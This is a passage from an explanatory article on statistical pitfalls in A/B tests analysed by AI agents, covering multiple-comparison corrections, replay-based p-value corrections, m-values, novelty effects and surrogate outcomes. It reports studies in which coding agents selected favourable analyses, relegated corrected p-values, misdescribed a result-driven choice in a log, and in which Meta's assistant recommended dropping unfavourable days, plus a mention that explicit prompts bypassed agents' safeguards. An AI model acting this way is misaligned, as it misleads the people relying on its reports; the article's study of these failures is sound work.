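The case is harder to judge if the fault is real but the shop checked the error log only because the p-value of 0.086 was disappointing. If the first result had been significant, nobody would have checked, and a fault that made guest checkout look better than it was would have stayed in the data. Even if each exclusion were correct, checking this selectively over many tests would give the new versions an unfair advantage. The shop can avoid this by checking every day of every test by the same rule.

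Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value assumes the analyst would have done the same analysis if the data had been different. Someone who runs only one test, but chooses it after looking at the data, can therefore have the same problem as someone who deliberately runs many. They call this problem the "garden of forking paths".

### Corrections for multiple comparisons

If the shop knows in advance which comparisons it will make, it can correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of comparisons. With 20 metrics, each must reach a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is 5%, so the correction works regardless of how the metrics are related. However, it lowers power, so the shop needs nearly twice as many visitors to detect the same lift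 with the same probability.

Holm's version is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. But the matching confidence intervals are more complicated and sometimes have no finite limit, as *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) notes.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared effects that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that satisfies

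p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

It then declares an effect for that metric and for all those before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first five positions are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.010 and 0.0125, so the procedure declares three effects. A Bonferroni correction would declare one, and an uncorrected analysis would declare five. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. It covers the declared effects as a group, so it no longer holds if an analyst reports only the most convenient of the three.

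None of these corrections works if m is wrong. Suppose an analyst tries 50 independent metrics, lists the five best and applies Bonferroni to those five. The threshold is then 0.01 when it should be 0.001, and the chance of at least one false positive is 39%. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections as a remedy for undisclosed flexibility. They argued that it is unclear which choices to count and that, without an explicit rule, the correction becomes another choice for the analyst.

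Counting every analysis and correcting for the number does not solve the problem if the data determined which ones the analyst ran. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. The agent reported a p-value of 0.027. It also counted the 26 analyses it had run and applied Holm's correction, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

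In 200 further runs, Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment labels so that there was no effect to find. The agent's count of analyses ranged from 12 to 1,252. When they reran the agent on parts of the original data, 25% to 36% of the runs settled on an analysis outside the first list of 26. That list was therefore too short to guarantee a 5% error rate, because it left out analyses the agent would have reported if the data had differed slightly. Even so, the finding no longer held after correcting for the 26 analyses on the list.

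### What Meta saw in its agent's sessions

Daley and colleagues reported in November 2026 that some users of Meta's assistant asked it to search for favourable results. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another noted that an experiment would become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Such requests occasionally succeeded. In some sessions the agent itself recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

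In the second request, the user knew the effect of the exclusion before having a reason for it, which is the reverse of the logging example. If the agent searches one day's records long enough, it may well find something unusual. A sound answer would apply the same check to every day and drop all the days that fail, including those that helped the new version.

Daley and colleagues write that the agent proposed such techniques "in a number of sessions", but they do not say how many sessions they examined or how often the agent refused. They also do not compare this with what the same employees did before they had an agent. The report therefore establishes that the behaviour occurs in a working tool at a large company, but not that it is common or that agents have made it more common. It also shows that accurate calculation does not prevent the problem. Ordinary code computes every reported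 number in Meta's system, so the p-value for a hand-picked week would be correct for that week.

### Cheap comparisons and complete logs

Agents may make metric shopping worse, mainly because they make each extra analysis quick and inexpensive. An analyst's time used to limit the search, but Meta's assistant answers each further request in seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes the risk as depending jointly on the time and money another run takes and the number of choices an analyst could defend. The paper covers experiments on AI agents, where a run takes seconds and costs pennies, but much the same applies when an agent analyses an A/B test.

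When an agent can quickly search many comparisons, it also finds smaller p-values. Among 1,000 independent comparisons with no real effect, the smallest p-value will probably be below 0.001, so a manager gains little protection by demanding stronger evidence than 0.05. As with tests stopped early, the estimated effect will also be too large. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) warns that confidence intervals for results chosen for their significance can miss the true effect too often.

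Part of this problem is older than agents: an employee can scan 20 metrics on a dashboard in a minute. Agents add most to the problem where the analysis used to require custom code, such as checking every seven-day window for each of six user groups.

One argument in defense of agents is that software can log every query they run, whereas nobody knows how many charts a human employee looked at before choosing one. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a system that records each attempt in order, with its score and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or crashed. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) warn in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that agents may make selective analysis much harder to detect, but they could trace how it arose in their own study because they had logged the full process.

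The reply is strongest when the company limits the agent's choices beforehand. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prove that if an agent must follow one of a fixed set of analysis paths, its false-positive rate cannot exceed that of a rule that declares an effect whenever any of the paths would. If the shop allows five metrics and two date ranges, it can simulate tests of useless changes and tighten the threshold until this rule errs at most 5% of the time. This 5% limit then holds whichever of the ten paths the agent picks, even if the shop replaces the language model, but only under conditions like those in the simulation. The threshold can be less strict than Bonferroni's because the simulation can reflect the overlap between metrics.

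A log is less useful for an open-ended search. It contains the queries the agent ran on these data, but not those it would have run on different data, which is why the list of 26 analyses failed. A raw count of queries also includes both searches for a broken button and searches for a favourable metric, so it would penalise an agent for careful debugging. The log also omits what people do outside the session. The Meta user who asked for reasons to remove a date already knew that removing it would work, and may have tried removing several other dates first.

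Logs therefore make an agent's search easier to investigate than a person's, provided somebody reads them. Meta now audits completed sessions for this reason. But where the agent or its user was free to choose the analysis, fresh data are a better safeguard than a corrected p-value. The shop can let the agent freely explore the results from half the visitors, have it commit to one comparison, and test that comparison once on the other half. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* recommends a similar reserve of unused data, but only as a practical guardrail, "not as a full cure". The protection is lost if anyone uses the second half of the data to choose another comparison.

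## Measuring whether an agent selected its result

An agent's logs don't show what it would have done with different data, but researchers can find out by giving it the same task hundreds of times and changing one thing. This works because an agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, which a human analyst can't do. Researchers can reword the request and see whether the conclusion changes, or remove every real effect from the data and count how often the agent still reports one.

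Most of this research uses coding agents, which write and run their own analysis code. The most common are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### Disagreement without pressure

Agents can reach different answers even when nobody favours a particular one. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code the same ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market, and the same six hypotheses about trends in market quality. Their results differed considerably, partly because the copies measured the same concept in different ways. "Nonstandard error" is the uncertainty that comes from analysts' choices, in addition to the standard error that comes from sampling.

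Disagreement of this kind need not favour any particular answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to let only evidence shape the conclusion. Results could be scattered because analysts lack either one, or because several methods are equally good. To detect selection, a study has to show that the agent's choices depend on the results or on what the person asking wants.

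*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for how agents behave when the question is fixed and nobody hints at an answer. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each used survey data that 73 human research teams had already analysed to test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral request, Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. The agents therefore reached this conclusion about as often as the human teams, even though Claude Code tried three times as many models.

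### When the request favours one answer

Asher and colleagues directly tested how pressure affects agents in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), using 640 sessions under eight prompts. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, this and a similar study found that explicit prompting could bypass the agents' safeguards and make them inflate their estimates, but standard or directional wording alone changed the estimates only modestly.

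Alizadeh and colleagues found that an agent's conclusion can change without a clear change in its estimates. In a second set of runs, they told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two in 20 to 18 in 20. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. Codex changed little on either measure, and its supportive verdicts rose from three to five.

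The paper's explanation is that Claude Code avoided committing itself to a decision rule, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Under the neutral request, 11 of 20 plans contained an explicit rule, compared with eight of 20 under the new one. But this can't be the whole explanation. Only 12 runs under the new request lacked a rule, so at least six of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs that had one. Under the neutral request, no run with a rule reached a supportive verdict. The agent wrote its rules under the new request after reading which verdict the user preferred, and they evidently did little to restrain it.

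The agent followed the instruction, so it would be unfair to call this deception. But someone who reads only the conclusion may never see the instruction. In an A/B test, an agent could correctly report the lift and its confidence interval but recommend a launch that they don't justify, and checking the numbers would not reveal the problem.

Giving the agent an opinion is a weaker form of pressure. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, used four disputed questions, about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing belief, for a total of 160 reports. All the agents used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The prompts told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result. Each agent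 fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

On all four questions, the two sides reached different, often opposed conclusions. On immigration, the gap between their estimated effects was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes.

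Judging by the logs, the two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again when each agent chose its main finding. For example, two agents with opposing beliefs both saw mostly negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to control for them. A competent analyst could defend either reaction, but each agent's reaction suited its belief.

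Newer models do not seem to respond the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed some of their methods, but supportive verdicts rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. Gunsilius and colleagues then repeated the immigration part of the Miao study with the original prompts and three different models. Among the reports that passed review, 22 of 37 from Sonnet 4.6 had a significant result in the direction of the assigned belief, compared with none from Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

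The prompts were the same, so the change of model is the likely reason. But all of these comparisons concern immigration, so the newer models might still be swayed on the other three questions. A model that resists a stated opinion may also still be swayed by a request for something interesting, and GPT-6-Luna did very badly with such requests.

### What a reviewer can see

Miao and colleagues also asked whether reviewers would object to the opposed conclusions. One AI agent first repaired errors in each analysis, and a different model then judged whether any serious methodological error remained. That model passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated a sample of 40 analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. In 31 of the 40 cases, or 78%, a majority of the three reviewers passed the analysis.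 The 78% is a rough figure because the reviewers often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The reviewers read a summary of the final analysis, with about as much detail as in a published paper. They did not see the other 99 models. They had to decide whether the chosen analysis was sound, and for most reports it probably was. An engineer who approves an agent's summary of an A/B test is in a similar position.

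### Significant findings where there is nothing to find

The evidence closest to an A/B test comes from Gunsilius and colleagues, who simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to the programme, and measured nine outcomes, including employment, debt and health, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The instructions fixed the type of regression but let the agent choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and any adjustments for their characteristics.

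According to the request, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agents were encouraged to explore, but also to discuss the finding's exploratory nature and the alternatives they had considered. If they had chosen their analyses without regard to the results, about 5% of the findings would have been significant.

| Agent | Significant findings | Of these, corrected for multiple tests | Corrected p-value in the opening lines | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening lines |
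|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Even if all 18 outcomes were independent, always picking the smallest p-value would give a significant finding only about 60% of the time. Three of the four agents exceeded that rate, so they must also have searched among adjustments or groups of participants.

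Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings somewhere in the report, typically for more than 300 tests. However, they never submitted the corrected p-value with the finding, and they seldom mentioned the correction in the opening lines. A careful reader of the whole report would usually learn that the finding was weak, but a manager who reads only the first paragraph, or software that extracts only the p-value, would miss this.

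To check that the simulated data had not caused the earlier results, Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published experiments, on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment labels in the first two and added an invented treatment to the third, so that again there was no true effect. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 99 of 102 runs.

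The chosen analyses worked properly. In a related simulation, the researchers took the programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for its findings and ran them on new data that contained no effects. The programs produced significant results in 4.1% to 5.9% of cases, about the rate expected of a valid test. The excess therefore came from choosing the analysis on the same data used to test it.

### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

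Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring how strongly an agent's choice depended on the result and correcting the p-value accordingly. For the shoe shop, their method would work as follows.

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one comparison, say tablet users' spending, with a p-value of u. It saves a program that repeats only that comparison.
2. The shop draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps a tenth of the visitors, and runs the saved program on them. It sorts the subsamples into those with a p-value of u or less, where the comparison looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and those with a larger p-value.
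3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original request, each with a different subsample from one of the two sets. They know nothing of the first run.
4. Each copy reports the analysis it has chosen and then compares it with the original one. The share choosing the same analysis is a₁ in the favourable subsamples and a₀ in the others.

The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ ÷ [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

Suppose u is 0.03, a₁ is 0.8 and a₀ is 0.3, and guest checkout has no effect on tablet spending in any of 1,000 tests. A valid p-value would be 0.03 or less in 30 of them, and the agent would report tablet spending in 80% of those, or 24. It would also report tablet spending in 30% of the other 970 tests, or 291. The shop would receive 315 reports about tablet spending, and 24 of them, or 7.6%, would have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.076, and the result is no longer significant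 at the 5% level.

The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the original, here about 2.5. It equals the probability that the agent reports this analysis when the result looks favourable, divided by the overall probability that the agent reports it. If the agent chooses tablet spending equally often in both sets, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays at 0.03. If the agent chooses it only when it looks favourable, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

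Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this calculation does not require a list of the analyses the agent might have chosen. The shop only needs to know whether each copy chose the same one, so the calculation is not affected by an incomplete list, such as the agent's list of 26 analyses in the minimum-wage example.

### What the replay correction assumes

The method depends above all on faithful reporting. The saved program must calculate the intended p-value, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two descriptions match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent" and recommend that a stronger model check the matches if the agent is weak.

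Replays can detect selection even when the agent misdescribes its motives. In one application, GPT-6-Luna compared six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. It had described the comparison in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". In the replays, however, its choice did depend on the result. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and in 32 of 500 others, which gives a multiplier of about 2.4.

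The sampling units also have to be independent, and each has to stay whole when the shop draws subsamples. If one customer visits five times, a subsample must include all five visits or none. The immigration data had 154,921 respondents in 46 countries, but the immigration figures varied by country and survey year, so the researchers drew 16 countries at a time and kept every respondent in them. The method does not cover data whose units depend on one another, such as a time series.

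The agent must also select in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data. It may instead notice a moderate effect on another metric among a million users but miss it in the noise among 100,000. More replays would not help, because they would only measure the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely. The agent also has to choose the original analysis reasonably often, or there will be too few matches to estimate a₁ and a₀. Matches are less likely when the request is open-ended, because the agent has more analyses to choose from.

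Finally, the user must write the request without looking at the results, because the method measures only selection by the agent. One of the Meta users mentioned earlier knew that removing one date would make the result significant. A replay would give every copy of the agent that user's request. If every copy found a reason to remove the date, the multiplier would be 1, and the method would leave the p-value unchanged.

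### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial selector whose behaviour they knew exactly. With 100 replays in each set, the method matched the exact correction on significance in 98% of cases. They then applied it to the simulated employment trials, with 640 replays per trial, and it reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. In the three real experiments with no effects, it reduced the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

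Selection was extreme in the employment trials. The agent chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the favourable subsamples but in only 0.31% of the others. Correcting for selection at those rates raises a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.25. In 19 of the 99 usable trials, the agent did not choose its original analysis in any replay, so the method gave no estimate and treated the result as not significant.

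This caution also causes some real effects to be missed. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment planned in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of trials. The replay correction confirmed the agent's finding in 49.5%. When the researchers ran the agent's chosen analysis on a new sample of the same size, the result was significant in 67.9%. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99.0% for the planned test, 87.9% for the replay correction and 98.0% for the new sample. A new sample is therefore the better check, but it requires a second experiment.

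Correcting a p-value does not always overturn the finding. In the immigration example, the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, still below 0.05. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna's p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043, although its uncertainty range, which reflects the limited number of replays, extended just past 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 on the minimum-wage data. When asked to lead with the most statistically compelling finding, it declined in 97% of the replays. It mentioned the famous study behind the data in almost a fifth of its sessions, so the researchers disguised the data, repeated the test and got nearly the same result. But the model reported a significant finding in 74% of the employment trials, where there was no real effect. A company that has tested an agent on one kind of task therefore cannot assume it will behave the same way on another.

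### Comparing a claim with the analyses that might have been reported

The m-value, short for "multiverse value", answers a different question. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers what other data might have looked like. Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and consider what other analyses might have been. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, and t is the reported result, then

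m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

Suppose the shop collects 200 acceptable ways to estimate the effect of guest checkout on purchases, which differ in how they treat returned orders, repeat visitors and extreme values. If only four give a gain at least as large as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 4 ÷ 200 = 0.04. The reported gain depends heavily on choices most of the other analyses did not make.

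People rarely record every analysis they consider, so Miao and colleagues use agents to generate the comparison set, a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with a favourable view of immigration, 20 with an unfavourable view and 20 with no view. The agents logged about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. Each run cost about $1.68, so the whole set cost about $100, and it can be reused for any number of claims about the same question and data.

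The middle 95% of these analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. This range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty here than sampling did.

Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by human teams in this distribution. If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and it was 40% among the statistically significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and some of these may look extreme only because the agents' set was too narrow.

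This illustrates the method's main assumption, that the comparison set represents what analysts could reasonably have reported. An m-value is defined only relative to a declared set, and whoever chooses the agents, prompts and review criteria shapes that set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with a more extreme opinion could make an unusual claim look ordinary without any change to the claim or the data. The method also requires the agents to log their analyses accurately and the reviewer to recognise the faulty ones. Analyses from the same run resemble one another, so 4,392 of them contain less information than the same number of independent analyses would.

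A typical claim can still be false, or selected by the agent. If chance put more of the eager buyers into the guest-checkout group, almost every way of measuring purchases would show a gain, and the m-value would be unremarkable. Gunsilius and colleagues computed an m-value of 0.23 for the immigration finding, well inside the normal range, although in the replays the agent was more than twice as likely to report the finding when it looked favourable.

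An unusual claim can also be true. Suppose guest checkout raises conversion and affects none of 19 other metrics. If the comparison set includes all 20, the real effect on conversion will look like an outlier. A company should therefore include only different ways of measuring the same effect.

It is also unclear what a reader should conclude from a wide range of results. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises this problem about multiverse analysis, in which someone repeats a study under many defensible combinations of choices: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" The m-value condenses the range into one number, but it does not show which analysis best answers the research question. The shop may have a good reason to exclude returned orders even if most of the 200 analyses include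 them.

### How far the findings apply to A/B tests

Much of this evidence comes from observational data, which leave an analyst with many more choices than a randomised test does. In the immigration study, results depended heavily on whether analysts used the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving, and whether they compared countries with one another or each country with its own past. Random assignment removes most of the choices about what to compare. To estimate the effect of guest checkout on conversion, the shop can subtract one group's conversion rate from the other's.

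The employment trials are a reason not to rely on this too much. They were randomised and the type of regression was fixed, yet GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant finding 98% of the time. It could do this because it was free to choose the outcome, the date and the group of participants. A testing dashboard offers the same choices. If the shop's software fixes the metric, the visitors and the dates before the test begins, the agent has almost nothing left to select, and the false-positive rate should stay close to 5%. The 54% to 98% range therefore applies to agents that can freely choose the comparison, and a company can decide how much of that freedom to give them.

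The relevance of the published rates also depends on how the request is worded. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding and, in the employment trials, did not test a neutral request for comparison. An employee who asks whether guest checkout raised conversion is making a request much closer to the neutral immigration task, where 10% to 15% of runs reached a supportive verdict. Requests for a compelling finding do occur in companies, as Meta's records show, and an agent instructed to find improvements receives one every time it runs. The published rates are therefore more relevant to open-ended searches for a win than to routine retrieval of a result.

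The replay correction suits A/B tests in that they often have hundreds of thousands of users, so even a tenth of the data is a large sample. The users are also usually independent, except when one user's treatment affects another's behaviour, as it can in a marketplace. However, the correction takes the data as given, so replaying an agent's analysis will not reveal whether it stopped the test because the result looked good. The shop still needs one of the sequential methods described earlier to account for that.

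Cost could be a greater obstacle. At $1.68 a run, 240 replays would cost about $400 for a single p-value. Replays for an agent that runs 100 experiments a week would cost $40,000 a week, twice the language model cost of YouTube's system over six months. A company might pay this for a major launch that it cannot easily test again. Otherwise, it would usually do better to repeat the winning test on new users, which gives more statistical power and does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

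Measuring the agent's general tendency to select results takes much less work than correcting each result. The company could take 200 past tests, shuffle the group labels so that no real effects remain, and give them to the agent with the usual request. About 10 significant findings would be expected by chance at the 5% level. If the agent returned 60, the company would know that the p-values it had been receiving were unreliable. It could repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

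## Novelty effects and stand-in outcomes

Suppose the shoe shop fixes its metric and dates in advance, analyses the test once and finds that guest checkout raises conversion. The measured increase is a fair estimate of the effect during those two weeks. But the shop will keep the new checkout for years, and customers may respond differently once they are used to it.

A novelty effect is a response to a change's newness, and it fades with time. For example, customers may try a new button out of curiosity. A primacy effect is a benefit that grows as people learn to use the change. Customers may buy less at first because a redesigned page has moved the things they look for. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls both effects "user-learning". They arise mainly among returning users, because first-time visitors never knew the old version.

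Seasonality can produce a similar pattern. Sales rise before Christmas in both groups, which doesn't bias the comparison, but an option to gift-wrap shoes would also have a larger effect then. A change in the mix of customers can produce the pattern too. Suppose the shop plots the lift by how many days each customer has used the site. Only frequent customers reach a tenth day, and many of them already have accounts, so guest checkout matters less to them. The lift would shrink as days of use increase, even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

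### How effects change over time

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its msn.com news page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7% and clicks on the button by 28%, but the button's gain shrank rapidly each day. People probably clicked because they expected their usual email page. Some then tried the neighbouring button, whose clicks rose by 27%. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. An agent told to raise clicks could have mistaken the first days' results for a success.

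Effects can also grow over time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that people become more or less willing to click on Google's search ads depending on the quality of the ads they have seen. The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), defines quality as an ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. Showing more ads may therefore bring in more money during a short test but teach people to ignore ads. The long-term studies usually lasted about three months each. Because the effects were strong on smartphones, Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and it reports that both users and the business benefited.

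In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora over 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to extra ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

Most product changes probably behave less dramatically. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that the size of an effect often shifts after the first few days but that its direction seldom reverses. They disagreed about how often the shift would alter a launch decision. Their examples include one effect that shrank and three that reversed:

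| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest: badges | Daily users +7% | +2.5% |
| YouTube: lower ranking for "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time −0.5% after three weeks | Above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook: fewer quality terms in the ranking, including one against clickbait | Impressions about +0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
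| Facebook: only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

These cases are not a random sample, because companies mostly reserve long experiments for important changes and reversals make more interesting publications. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

### Ten gains that fade

Suppose the shop's agent finds a change that raises conversion by 4% in the first week, and the lift halves every week until it is gone. A two-week test measures the average of 4% and 2%, which is 3%. If the agent tests ten such changes for two weeks each and ships them all, it will record a total gain of 1.03¹⁰ − 1, or 34%, even though the lasting gain is zero.

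| Length of each test | Measured lift | Lift in the final week | Recorded total for ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.0% | 4.0% | 48% |
| 2 weeks | 3.0% | 2.0% | 34% |
| 4 weeks | 1.9% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 8 weeks | 1.0% | 0.03% | 10% |

Longer tests help less than one might expect, because the average effect still includes the first weeks. The final week is a better guide to the lasting effect, but its estimate is noisier because it uses less data.

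The shop's manager would not notice the mistake from the sales figures at first. Most customers first see each change when it launches, so their novelty response begins then. If the agent launched a change every two weeks, conversion would settle at about 5.3% above its original level in launch weeks (4% from the newest change, 1% from the one before, and so on) and 2.7% above it in the weeks between. The manager would see a real gain after every launch, and the gains would disappear only when the agent stopped launching changes.

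A fast loop favours such changes because it can select only on the results available when it decides. Suppose a redesign lowers conversion by 2% in the first week, while regular customers relearn the page, has no effect in the second week, and raises conversion by 2% from then on. A two-week test shows an average change of −1%, so the agent rejects the redesign, despite its lasting gain, and keeps the change whose gain fades. This happens even if the agent reports everything honestly, and it adds to the overestimates that come from picking winners. Nothing suggests that the gains from Kuaishou's A/B Agent were novelty effects, but its rounds of one or two days were too short to show whether the gains would last.

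Tests of language-model products can miss gains that take time to appear, for a similar reason. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that an experiment may not show a new model's improvement on tasks that users have not yet learned to give it.

### Predicting the long term from the short term

Companies usually care about results over quarters or years, so they decide on the basis of a stand-in. A proxy metric is a single early measurement, such as orders in the first two weeks. A surrogate index combines one or more early measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome. If μ(S) is the predicted outcome for a customer with early measurements S, the estimated long-term effect is

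average of μ(S) in the treatment group − average of μ(S) in the control group

Suppose past data show that customers who order twice in two weeks place six orders over the year, and all others place two. Guest checkout raises the share who order twice from 10% to 11%. The index then predicts 0.01 × (6 − 2) = 0.04 extra orders per customer per year.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two conditions for this to give the right answer. Surrogacy means that, among customers with the same index, the long-term outcome does not depend on which version they had. Comparability means that early and later behaviour are related in the same way in the past data and in the new test.

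Guest checkout could violate surrogacy because customers without accounts may be harder to reach with reminders, so they may order less later in the year even if they ordered twice at the start. Comparability would fail if the past data came from before a competitor opened. The figures of six and two orders may also mislead, because people who order twice early tend to be keener on shoes, and persuading someone else to place a second order does not make them equally keen. Goli and colleagues found that methods based on such non-experimental data could get the direction of an effect wrong. With these methods, more ads appeared to reduce paid subscriptions to Pandora, whereas the experiment showed an increase.

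A permanent change also keeps affecting customers after the test ends, which can violate the surrogacy assumption. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the surrogate method to such changes. The adapted method outperformed existing methods in two experiments on the messaging platform WeChat, each with more than a million users.

Optimising for a proxy can stop it from predicting the outcome it stands in for. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, past experiments show that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, and a team then starts sending notifications every seven days, which could raise the first without raising the second. An agent that tries hundreds of ways to raise a proxy is likely to find such shortcuts sooner, and some agents can rewrite the reward they optimise.

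YouTube partly addresses this problem by using both fast offline scores and slower live metrics. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can score better on a poorly defined reward while user satisfaction falls. Their offline agent therefore uses past live results to avoid ideas that looked good offline but failed with real users. But the live metrics are also stand-ins, and they arrive within days or weeks, whereas Google's ad studies took about three months.

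The best evidence in favour of short tests comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data to predict a metric averaged over 63 days. The statistical conclusion matched that of the full 63 days about 95% of the time, but a rule that never declared an effect would have matched about 79% of the time. The short method found 65% of the changes that were significant improvements at 63 days. About one in five of the changes it picked was not a significant improvement at 63 days, but none was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 53% more tests would make up for the missed improvements, while two-week tests could as much as quadruple testing capacity.

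For ordinary changes to Netflix's algorithms, that is a good argument for speed. But a 63-day average includes the first two weeks, so the fading change described above would still show a 0.9% lift. The calculation also assumes that new changes have the same distribution of effects as old ones, which is doubtful if an agent designs its changes to do well in the first 14 days.

### Simulated users

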